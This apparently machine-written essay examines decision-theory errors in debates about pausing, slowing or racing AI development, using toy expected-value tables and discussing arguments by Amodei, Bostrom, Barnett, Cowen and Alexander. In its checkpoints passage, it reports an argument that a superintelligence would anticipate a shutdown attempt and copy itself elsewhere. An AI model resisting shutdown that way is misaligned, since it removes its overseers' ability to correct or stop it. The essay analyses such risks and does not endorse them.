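# Elementary decision theory mistakes in debates about AI strategy

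## What a decision analysis is and where it enters debates about AI

Decision analysis is a method for choosing between courses of action when their outcomes are uncertain. According to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, Ronald Howard coined the term in 1966. Two years later, in the first book on the subject, Howard Raiffa described it as a way to reach a choice "consistent with personal basic judgments and preferences". The analyst takes a person's beliefs and aims as given and works out which choice they support.

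People who argue about AI strategy regularly use parts of decision analysis, often without calling it that. They ask whether the benefits of advanced AI are worth its risks, or whether waiting a few years would teach us enough to justify the wait. The risk they have in mind is often a catastrophe in the strict sense of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. Some of their arguments contain mistakes that people learn to avoid in a first course in decision theory. Finding those mistakes requires knowing the correct procedure.

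### The parts of a decision analysis

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the parts of a decision analysis with the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The walker's options are to take it or leave it. Rain is an uncertain event outside the walker's control. Each combination of option and event leads to one of three outcomes, in which the walker is dry but encumbered, wet, or dry and unencumbered. The walker needs a probability for each outcome, a number for how good it is, and a rule for choosing between the options based on these numbers.

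Suppose the chance of rain is 60%, and the walker rates being dry but carrying an umbrella at 5, being wet at 0, and being dry without an umbrella at 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, which averages 4, so the walker should take it. If the ratings are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella averages 4.4 and taking it gives 4, so the walker should leave it. A decision analysis therefore requires estimates of how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order, and these are much harder to make for the future of humanity than for a walk.

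Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but choices in AI strategy usually do affect the chances of each outcome. Each option therefore needs its own conditional probabilities, such as the chance of catastrophe given a race and the chance given a delay. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this point in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He recalls that people used to imagine that building AI was like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks this was wrong because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right about the method, whatever one thinks of his policy. We can't use a single figure for "the risk from AI" to choose between options unless we know which option it assumes.

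### Expected value and a worked example

The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, given that choice:

$$EV(A) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid A) \times V(o)$$

Here *A* is the option, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P*(*o* | *A*) is the probability of outcome *o* if one chooses *A*, and *V*(*o*) is how good that outcome is. Philosophers usually call the value "utility" and the sum "expected utility". The values are not amounts of money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that it can be sensible for a rich man, but not for a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000, although the ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average for both.

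A toy version of the AI decision, with simple, invented numbers, illustrates the rule. A good transition to advanced AI is worth 100, a world that never builds advanced AI is worth 10, and catastrophe is worth 0. Going at full speed carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Delaying for two years lowers the value of a good transition to 98, because the benefits arrive later. The delay is equally likely to cut the risk to 10% or to leave it at 20%.

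| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 | 80 |
| Two-year delay, if it cuts the risk | 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 0 | 88.2 |
| Two-year delay, if it does not | 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 0 | 78.4 |
| Two-year delay, overall | 0.5 × 88.2 + 0.5 × 78.4 | 83.3 |
| Never building advanced AI | 1 × 10 | 10 |

The delay beats full speed by 3.3 points on average, but it has an even chance of achieving nothing and leaving the world 1.6 points worse off than full speed would. If that happened, the delay would still have been a good decision, though anyone who judges decisions by their results would call it a blunder.

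The two ends of the scale are arbitrary, because multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the ranking of the options. The values in between describe which gambles someone would accept. Rating the late good outcome at 98 means accepting up to a 2% chance of catastrophe to have the good outcome two years sooner. Rating a world without advanced AI at 10 means being indifferent between that world and a gamble with a 10% chance of the good transition and a 90% chance of catastrophe. Anyone who would prefer that world to the gamble should rate it higher, but never building becomes the best option only if the rating exceeds 83.3.

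Two more quantities often come up in arguments about AI. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. It is zero if no possible finding would change the choice. Option value is the extra expected value of being able to choose later, after learning more, compared with committing now. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, appeals to option value when it says that society "may need the option to buy time".

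### Why maximise expected value

One argument for the rule is that somebody who takes the same bet many times will almost certainly end up with an average gain close to the bet's expected value. This is a good reason for a casino to follow the rule, but a much weaker one for humanity to follow it in a choice it makes only once. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry raises the same objection about choosing a career or a spouse.

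The better-known arguments start from what consistent preferences look like. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, then one can assign values to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. The conditions, in rough form, are these:

- The person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
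- Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- A preference between two gambles survives when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both the values and a single set of probabilities from preferences between acts, using a longer list of similar conditions on those preferences. His version suits AI better because there is no series of past AI transitions from which to calculate a frequency.

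Both theorems imply that a person whose preferences do not fit expected value must break at least one condition, but neither determines what anyone should believe or want. Some philosophers are content to break a condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality" and then surveys the dissenters. Some of them would treat very small probabilities as zero. Lara Buchak lets a person's attitude to risk give extra weight to the worse outcomes. In the toy example, a risk-avoidant person following her rule still prefers the delay to full speed. The choice of rule can matter a great deal for extreme risks, where a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else in the sum.

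### Four disputes in late 2026

The most public of the disputes is over pausing AI development. A pause is a temporary halt to building more capable AI, while a slowdown lowers the rate of progress without halting it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026, so the dispute is now largely about how much to slow down and how. Amodei wants a slowdown and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal would require developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin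 2026). By contrast, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose plan, described in Axios' *First look*, would delay superintelligence until 2040.

The dispute about racing concerns what to do when a rival may not wait. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing looks best to each lab but leaves all of them worse off (Gilson, 2026). In late 2026, signs of cooperation between states are mixed. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They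 also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording. But Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while officials discussed them (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), and Lim and Kok (2026) described accusations of AI theft and plenty of mistrust in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Amodei would seek coordination with China while keeping export controls. Lifland would pause first, and resume only if negotiation failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing regardless.

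The funding question is how much to spend on reducing the risk, and on what. Jones estimates that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year, which he calls "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In his 10 million simulations under varying assumptions, the best level of spending averaged slightly above 8% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs, either because the risk was negligible or because the money would have achieved nothing. Even a large danger justifies spending only if the spending would reduce it.

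Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing AI research without people. *Pacing the Frontier* reports that leading companies think they may be close to automating that research, and adds that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict. Amodei believes that progress has been drastically faster since the summer of 2026. Lifland and his colleagues have tried to model how the dates would change if developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to build later ones. In their median projection, full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later, though they attach wide uncertainty to that figure. Anyone who plans around a date has to decide what to do about the chance that it is wrong.

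### Mistakes and disputed premises

People on every side of debates about AI strategy sometimes reason badly. They also accuse one another of reasoning badly when they actually disagree about facts or values. Decision theory offers a way to distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as "a minimal account of rationality", one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. By this standard, a step in an argument is a mistake if it fails whatever probabilities and values one holds. If some consistent set of probabilities and values would make the step sound, then it rests on a premise about which reasonable people differ. One can argue against that premise, but relying on it is not an error of reasoning.

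Counting only an option's benefits is a clear mistake. Suppose someone argues that developing AI at full speed is better than delaying because it leads to a future worth 100, while delay leads to one worth 98. This leaves out the risk of catastrophe, which the same person puts at 20%. The conclusion could still be true, for instance if delay were certain not to lower the risk, but the reasoning would be faulty even then, because which option is better depends on the harms of each as well as the benefits.

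Whether future people count is a different sort of question, which no theorem about expected value settles. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people already alive, while an impersonal view also counts those of possible future people. A person can hold either view consistently, though the two can put very different values on extinction.

Disputed premises can be about facts too. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that an extra year or two spent on making AI systems reliably do what people intend could "greatly reduce the risk". Lifland does not think the world is only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to do that for superintelligence, and concludes that the slowdown must last many years. In the toy example, someone certain that a two-year delay would halve the risk values it at 88.2. Someone certain that it would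 change nothing values it at 78.4, which is lower than the value of full speed. These two people choose differently because of this one belief, and neither has made a mistake. The toy example does not include a delay as long as the one Lifland thinks is needed.

A mistake in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false, since somebody else may have a better argument for it. But we can correct the faulty step, keep the author's other premises, and see what happens to the conclusion. The conclusion is *reversed* if the corrected argument favours a different option. This happens to the case for full speed just given, where full speed is ahead by 100 to 98 when catastrophe is left out but behind by 80 to 83.3 when it is included.

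The conclusion is *weakened* if it may still be right but now needs a further premise, or holds only by a narrow margin. For example, a campaigner who says that any delay that lowers the risk is worthwhile is also counting only benefits, in this case those of waiting. Once the campaigner accepts that waiting loses two points, the conclusion depends on how much the delay lowers the risk. A delay that cut the risk from 20% to 19% would score 79.4, which is less than full speed.

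The conclusion is *left standing* if the corrected argument still supports it comfortably. Suppose someone defends building advanced AI at all by comparing the value of a good transition, 100, with the value of never building it, 10. They have left out the possibility of catastrophe, as the advocate of full speed did. Including it lowers the 100 to an expected value of 80, which is still eight times the value of never building.

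## Listing the options and valuing their outcomes

In the running example, full speed has an expected value of 80 and never building advanced AI has 10, so anyone who compares only these two will choose full speed. Once we add the two-year delay, at 83.3, full speed is no longer the best choice, although its probabilities and values haven't changed. The first comparison correctly showed that full speed is better than never building, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that full speed is best.

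The correct procedure is to list the options before scoring any of them, and to include options that differ in timing and method as well as the two extremes. Options that nobody could carry out don't belong on the list, though people often disagree about which those are. Leaving out an option one believes is available is a mistake, but the belief that no others are available is a premise that can be disputed like any other.

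### Weighing a plan against its own risks

Katja Grace, who surveys AI experts about the future, argues on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet that people often leave out options in this way. Many of the 800 AI researchers in her chart put a serious probability on both the destruction of humanity and something close to utopia. She writes that people look at a forecast with a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of utopia and sum it up as "net positive on AI". She compares this to feeling optimistic about driving to a new job at 200 miles per hour because there is only a 10% chance of dying in a crash on the way and a 30% chance that the job will radically improve your life. The driver should compare 200 miles per hour with a normal speed, and we should likewise compare the current route to advanced AI with other routes.

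This holds however one weighs utopia against extinction. Suppose another route had a 5% chance of extinction, the same 30% chance of utopia, and otherwise led to something in between. Everyone who prefers the in-between outcome to extinction should prefer that route, whether or not they think the first one is good on balance. Grace adds that people who expect wonderful things from AI should generally be less keen on a careless route, because they have more to lose. This is true in the running example, where delay would lead by 6.6 points instead of 3.3 if a good transition were worth 200 and a late one 196.

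Elon Musk has made the kind of comparison that Grace objects to. According to The News International, he put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10% or 20% and said that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". He went further in an interview with *The Economist* in July 2026. A Chinese account of it, IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026), has him saying that even if a stop button existed, perhaps we shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone. But a rocket with a 20% chance of exploding will most likely arrive, and that alone is no reason to board it. (Musk said that he would board one, supposing he could do nothing about the risk.)

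We can correct Musk's argument by putting the 20% chance of catastrophe back in. If the button stops AI for good, he is still right not to press it, by 80 to 10. If it stops AI for two years, the running example favours pressing it, by 83.3 to 80. He doesn't say which button he means, so the correction weakens his conclusion. He also says that he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to. That is a claim about which options exist, and someone who believes stopping AI is impossible makes no mistake by not listing it as an option.

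A commenter on Grace's post makes a more careful version of this defence. The commenter sees no route that resembles driving at a normal speed, because an attempted pause would make it more likely that a less responsible organisation builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The commenter thinks "unusually thoughtful policies might cut the risk in half", but that humanity would still be driving recklessly even then. Grace had already accepted that the other routes might all be bad or impossible, but she doubted that people who weigh utopia against doom had checked.

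People dispute whether a pause would give the lead to someone worse. Even if the commenter is right that it would, there are still two routes, and one is half as dangerous as the other. In the running example, a policy that halved the risk without any delay would be worth 90, compared with 80 for full speed. So the objection doesn't refute Grace's conclusion, though it does suggest that her analogy makes the alternative look safer than it is.

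### Treating the alternative as safe

People who want to slow AI down also use analogies in which staying put has almost no downside. In the television interview *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, the technology critic Aza Raskin asked the presenter Lester Holt to imagine boarding a plane when half its engineers thought there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone. Holt asked to be left at the gate.

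Staying at the gate is the right choice for a passenger, because missing a flight does little harm. A world that never builds advanced AI loses much more. In the running example, staying at the gate for good is worth 10 and boarding is worth 80. Raskin's colleague Tristan Harris, though, was complaining about the speed of the race, saying that companies couldn't deploy AI that quickly "and also get it right". He may well be correct, but the plane analogy can't show that, because it leaves out whatever people lose by waiting. Including that loss weakens the case for slowing down but doesn't reverse it.

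In 2023, Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compared building even "safer AI" to playing Russian roulette with humanity as the stake and nearly all the chambers loaded. They wrote that there is "no hurry to develop superintelligence".

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having a risky operation for severe heart disease. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette goes home safely, but the patient may die in surgery and can expect to live only a few more months without it. Bostrom writes that the choice is "between different risky trajectories". About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. A world that gave it up would also still face dangers from other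 technologies.

This analogy includes what happens if the patient refuses, and it allows a third option, waiting for a more skilful surgeon. It fits less well when applied to humanity as a whole. Old age and disease kill each of us, but humanity has survived the death of every earlier generation. A patient's children also survive a failed operation, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence would kill them too.

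Counting the deaths that happen anyway doesn't change Yampolskiy's conclusion, because he thinks catastrophe is nearly certain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his estimate as 99.99%. In the running example, a launch at that risk would be worth 0.01, while never building would be worth 10. His premises seem to support more than the pause he and Hunt asked for, because they both believe there is no way to control a self-improving AI, and in that case waiting would not make a launch safer.

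### Bostrom's 97% threshold

Bostrom starts with a simple choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He takes the average person alive today to have about 40 years left, since world life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is around 0.07%. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, or about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Writing *x* for the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

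$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97.1\%$$

At a 97% risk, a launch offers a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life. That averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people would have without a launch. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom also allows for the possibility that life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer. If *L*₀ and *L*₁ are life expectancy without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life in each case, the condition becomes

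$$x < 1-\frac{q_0 L_0}{q_1 L_1}$$

A life twice as good raises the two thresholds to 98.6% and 66.7%.

These figures compare launching now with never launching, so we can't use them to decide whether to launch now or later. Suppose the risk today is 97%, and one year of safety work would reduce it to 90%. If people have 40 years left on average, their chance of dying during that year is about one in 40. Waiting would still give them an average of more than 130 years of life, compared with 42 for launching now and 40 for never launching. Bostrom points out that the simple model treats the choice as binary, and he builds others that compare launch dates and often favour waiting.

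Readers suggested further options when Bostrom posted the paper online. One argued that less autonomous and less general AI could also bring large benefits, so it was a "terribly false dichotomy" to say humanity must either build superintelligence or give up hope of becoming wiser and more capable. Others asked about medical research into ageing and about cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would let people wait longer for superintelligence.

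The threshold does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable, although Bostrom headed his list of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk". When a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* took the model to endorse such a risk, he replied that saying so could be "highly misleading". He had meant only that, under the stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. He told another reader that he had picked the figure of 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to answer opponents of AI who claimed or implied the opposite. His claim about life expectancy is unaffected, but the claim that people should accept a 97% risk needs two further premises: that no safer option exists, and that average length of life is the right measure of value. The first is false if a year's work could lower the risk to 90%.

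### What life expectancy leaves out

Ranking options by life expectancy treats every extra year as equally valuable, so 1,400 years are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Hardly anyone feels this way about their own life. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though the flip leaves their life expectancy unchanged. As an illustration, if we score a life by the square root of its length, the 97% threshold falls to 83% and the 33% threshold falls to 18%. Bostrom's later models also let the value of extra years diminish.

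Some very different outcomes also have the same life expectancy, because it doesn't depend on how equally the years are shared or on whether there are future generations. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that we could read the risk of doom as the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97% of people, and give the others 1,400 years, would then score the same as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The commenter thinks almost everybody would find the first horrible, and that anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the second is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants. Bostrom replied that there may be other reasons to object to killing people at random, including the very unequal outcomes.

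The list of options and the value of their outcomes both depend on whose interests count. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view throughout the paper and says he has left the impersonal view for another time. One critic complained that this choice "trivially overdetermines the answer". Bostrom told another commenter that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He suggested that it might be one party in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which several moral views have a say.

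In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculations give no weight to people's preferences about what happens after their own deaths. Many people, including Häggström, have such preferences. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Someone who agrees with him would leave a launch without that consent off the list of options, however high its expected value.

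Even a modest concern for future people can greatly increase how long someone would wait to launch. A commenter re-ran one of Bostrom's models of launch dates with an initial risk of 20%, which safety work reduces by a tenth each year. People who care only about their own life expectancy do best to launch after eight months, and can then expect to live 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they can wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. The commenter admits that this method is crude. It finds the longest wait that such people would accept, which isn't necessarily the best one.

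A scale that starts at immediate death can't represent anything worse than death. Another reader argued that if powerful people controlled superintelligence, everyone else might end up in servitude they could never escape. Such an outcome needs a negative value. If a 5% chance of an outcome worth −100 replaced an equal chance of a good outcome under full speed, the expected value of full speed would fall from 80 to 70. Every other option that leads to advanced AI could carry a similar risk, so the ranking might not change.

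### Whether a future run by AIs has value

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI who opposes a pause, questions the value of zero that most people assign to catastrophe. He says effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, usually base their case for delay on the vast number of lives the future could contain. In their view, an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of those lives, while a delay would only postpone it slightly. So if delay makes catastrophe even a little less likely, the gain outweighs anything people alive today would lose by waiting.

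Barnett thinks this argument works for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind, but not for AI. If AIs killed or permanently disempowered humanity, they could still build a civilisation across the galaxy. A consistent utilitarian gives equal weight to the well-being of all beings, whatever they are made of, and so has no built-in reason to prefer a human future to an AI one. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay relies on a preference for the human species. He compares AIs replacing humanity to each generation of humans replacing the last. He accepts that killing everyone alive would be terrible, and that a utilitarian could favour delay for other reasons, such as the possibility that AIs might not be conscious, but he says that advocates of delay seldom give those reasons.

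One respondent objected that Barnett had given no evidence for the very strong claim that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one. Barnett answered that nobody has good evidence in either direction, so the best response is to suspend judgement. Others argued that the evidence isn't evenly balanced, because our descendants will share our genes and culture, and therefore most of our values, whereas AIs probably won't care about the same things. Some said they value human civilisation for its own sake. Barnett doesn't object to that as a moral view, only to presenting it as impartial utilitarianism.

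A decision analysis needs an expected value for the AI future, so it isn't enough to suspend judgement about it. Suppose an impartial utilitarian expects an AI future to be worth 90% as much as a human one. A takeover would then destroy a tenth of the future's value, which is still a much larger loss than a few years' delay would cause. The usual case for delay fails only if she expects an AI future to be worth almost exactly as much as a human one, or more. Barnett has therefore weakened the case for delay, which needs a premise about the value of AI civilisations that its supporters often leave unstated. Someone who supplies that premise, or who openly prefers a human future, can still conclude that delay is better.

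Barnett also argues that delay would do people alive now more harm than good. He supposes that the risk of catastrophe is 2% and that a ten-year pause would halve it, lowering each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point. Over the same ten years, about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die of other causes, and he assumes that AI could have saved them. A respondent agreed that pausing is a mistake if future lives count for nothing and the pause lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected a considerably larger reduction.

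The same respondent suggested that better policies might achieve much of what a pause would while still allowing substantially better biological research, but dismissed this point as nitpicking. It is a serious objection because it adds a third option to Barnett's two. If such a policy is possible, it weakens his argument for pressing ahead, even if pressing ahead is better than a full pause.

### Testing a conclusion under several sets of values

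We can use a decision analysis without first settling these disputes about value. We keep the probabilities fixed, change the values, and see whether the ranking of the options changes. The table shows the results for the running example.

| Values | Full speed | Two-year delay | Never building |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the running example | 80 | 83.3 | 10 |
| Only people alive now count, scored in years of life | 80 | 80.8 | 3 |
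| All future people count, so two years hardly matter | 80 | 85 | 10 |
| As in the running example, but catastrophe is worth 80 because AI civilisation has value | 96 | 95.3 | 10 |
| As in the running example, but a world without advanced AI is worth 90 | 80 | 83.3 | 90 |

The second row uses Bostrom's figures. Forty years are worth about 3 on a scale where 1,400 years are worth 100, and a late success is worth 95 because roughly 5% of people would die during a two-year wait. Each set of values has its own scale, so we can compare scores only within a row and can't add up the columns to find an overall winner.

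Delay beats full speed in every row except the fourth, so that conclusion doesn't depend on choosing between the person-affecting and impersonal views. But it is fragile in the second row, where the score is an average over people whose interests conflict. Someone with only 20 years left has about a 10% chance of dying during the delay, which lowers delay's score for them to around 77, so they would do better with full speed. Bostrom likewise argues that the old and the sick have more reason than the young to want an early launch.

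When the ranking does change, the next step is to find the break-even point, the value at which two options are equally good. If *c* is the value of catastrophe, full speed scores 80 + 0.2*c* in the running example and delay scores 83.3 + 0.15*c*. The two are equal when *c* is 66, and delay scores higher when *c* is lower. Someone who thinks that a future run by AIs would be worth only half as much as a good human one can therefore prefer the delay whether or not they accept Barnett's view of the usual case.

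## Estimating the chance of catastrophe

A single "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, isn't enough, because each option needs its own probability. Even the running example needs two: 20% at full speed and an average of 15% with the delay. A usable estimate also specifies which policies are assumed and by when the catastrophe would happen.

### What an estimate takes for granted

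The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of catastrophe at about 5% in his 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and later raised his estimate to about 10%. The Future Fund, a foundation that offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI, estimated 15%. Alex Bates pointed out in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, his 2022 essay for that contest, that the estimates are of different things. Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe before 2070, allowing for the possibility that nobody could build the necessary AI by then. The Future Fund assumed that somebody does build it and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Carlsmith gave the technology a 65% chance of being feasible by 2070, so his 5% rises to about 8% if we assume that it is.

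The number of decisions an estimate covers also matters. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, observes that each choice to build or release a slightly more advanced system may add very little risk, while the whole series adds a lot. If each of a hundred releases carries a 0.2% risk, the total risk is about 18%. The 0.2% figure is the right one for deciding on a single release, but a government deciding whether the series should continue needs the 18% figure.

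Many forecasts also include a prediction about policy. The commenter on Grace's post who saw no safe route to advanced AI wrote that their p(doom) depended heavily on how the leaders of AI companies would behave, and that they expected changes of course as new evidence arrived. This is a sensible way to forecast, but others can easily misuse the result.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if governments require no safeguards and 5% if they do, and a forecaster is 80% sure that they will. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. A minister who reads it may think that safeguards could remove a 10% risk at most, and so refuse to give up more than 10 points for them on the scale of the running example. They are worth 25 points, because they reduce the risk from 30% to 5%. As the forecaster becomes surer that governments will require safeguards, her estimate falls, and this minister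 seems to have less reason to require them.

A popular argument against worrying about AI can lead to the same mistake. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls it the checkpoints argument. It says that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI before it can destroy them. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, of Google's parent company Alphabet, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI wiping them out and turn off the computers.

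Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would expect an attempt to shut it down and could copy itself elsewhere first. They think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but it works only if people recognise the danger and cooperate. They doubt people would, because no leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. This evidence is weaker now that the four biggest labs have endorsed a slower pace, though labs can endorse a slowdown without carrying it out.

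People disagree about whether humans would step in, and someone who is confident that they would can reasonably forecast a low risk. But that forecast can't show that stepping in is unnecessary, because it depends on people doing so. If stepping in is what keeps the risk low, people should do it unless its downsides outweigh the risk it removes. Pinker's advice still holds, since deciding not to build the machine is itself an intervention. By 2023, Schmidt had changed his mind and was warning of existential risk, mainly from people misusing AI.

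Pessimists can make the opposite mistake. A high estimate that assumes nobody changes course is no evidence that changing course would be useless.

### From "nobody knows" to "probably fine"

Some people think we know too little to make such estimates at all. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argued that nobody foresaw how the printing press or fossil fuels would change the world, and that nobody can foresee what AI will do either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely, and called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like any other future one might imagine. He concluded that we should "take the plunge".

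The blogger Scott Alexander, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summed up the fallacy as inferring that because we have no idea what will happen, "it'll be fine". To test this reasoning, he imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do.

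Alexander considered three possible stronger versions of the argument. The first is to start with an estimate close to zero because major inventions have never killed everybody. But one could also start close to 100%, because more intelligent species of human have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, so somebody has to argue for one comparison over the other. The second is to list a hundred possible futures and give extinction one chance in a hundred, but the answer depends on how finely one divides the futures. The third is to treat the risk as zero until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander compared this to doctors saying early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the matter.

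Cowen's premise could be true even if the risk is high. Suppose there are 200 possible futures, each with a probability of 0.5%. Each is unlikely, but if 40 of them end in catastrophe, the risk is 20%.

Cowen called Alexander's account a gross misrepresentation. According to *AI 6 Agents of Change*, he complained that Alexander had ignored his main point, that all this is happening anyway, as well as the argument about China and the possibility that we can't make AI safer until we have seen more of it. He also cited Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can express as a probability. Alexander replied that China's refusal to stop burning coal would be a serious obstacle to fighting climate change, but no reason to give up. In *Open Thread 270*, he wrote that the dispute was partly about whether he had misunderstood the original essay.

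Cowen is right that his essay contains a second argument. He wrote that the calm period most Americans have lived through is ending whatever they do about AI, so they can't choose to stay put, and that waiting might only produce "a 'more Chinese' version of the alignment problem". Reasonable people dispute these premises about options and rivals. But it is still a mistake to infer from ignorance that the risk is low. Appealing to Knightian uncertainty doesn't justify that inference, because someone who can't give the risk any probability can't call it distant either.

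Without that step, the case for going ahead is weaker because it depends entirely on the other premises. Those premises rule out never building advanced AI, but they don't obviously rule out building it two years later. Cowen favours work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

### From "nobody knows" to "probably doom"

Ignorance is an equally poor reason to expect the worst. At the end of his reply, Alexander wrote that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", we should give it a probability of 50%. This can't be a general rule, because someone who knew nothing about AI would have to give 50% to extinction, 50% to utopia and 50% to everything in between, which adds up to 150%. Counting scenarios, which Alexander had just rejected, has the same flaw. His own estimate of 33% doesn't come from this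 rule, since he says he has thought about the question a lot.

A less obvious version puts the burden of proof on the optimists. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne begin by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what might save us. Vredenburgh thinks their approach has the advantage of making people who are confident of survival explain why. The approach works well for finding gaps in an optimist's reasoning, and it is sound if one then gives each means of survival an honest probability. But it would be a mistake to conclude that we are probably doomed just because nobody has proved that we will survive.

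A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History* suggested that if we really were radically uncertain, optimists would become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. By that standard, ignorance is as much a problem for Eliezer Yudkowsky as for Cowen. *AI 6 Agents of Change* gives Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as above 90%.

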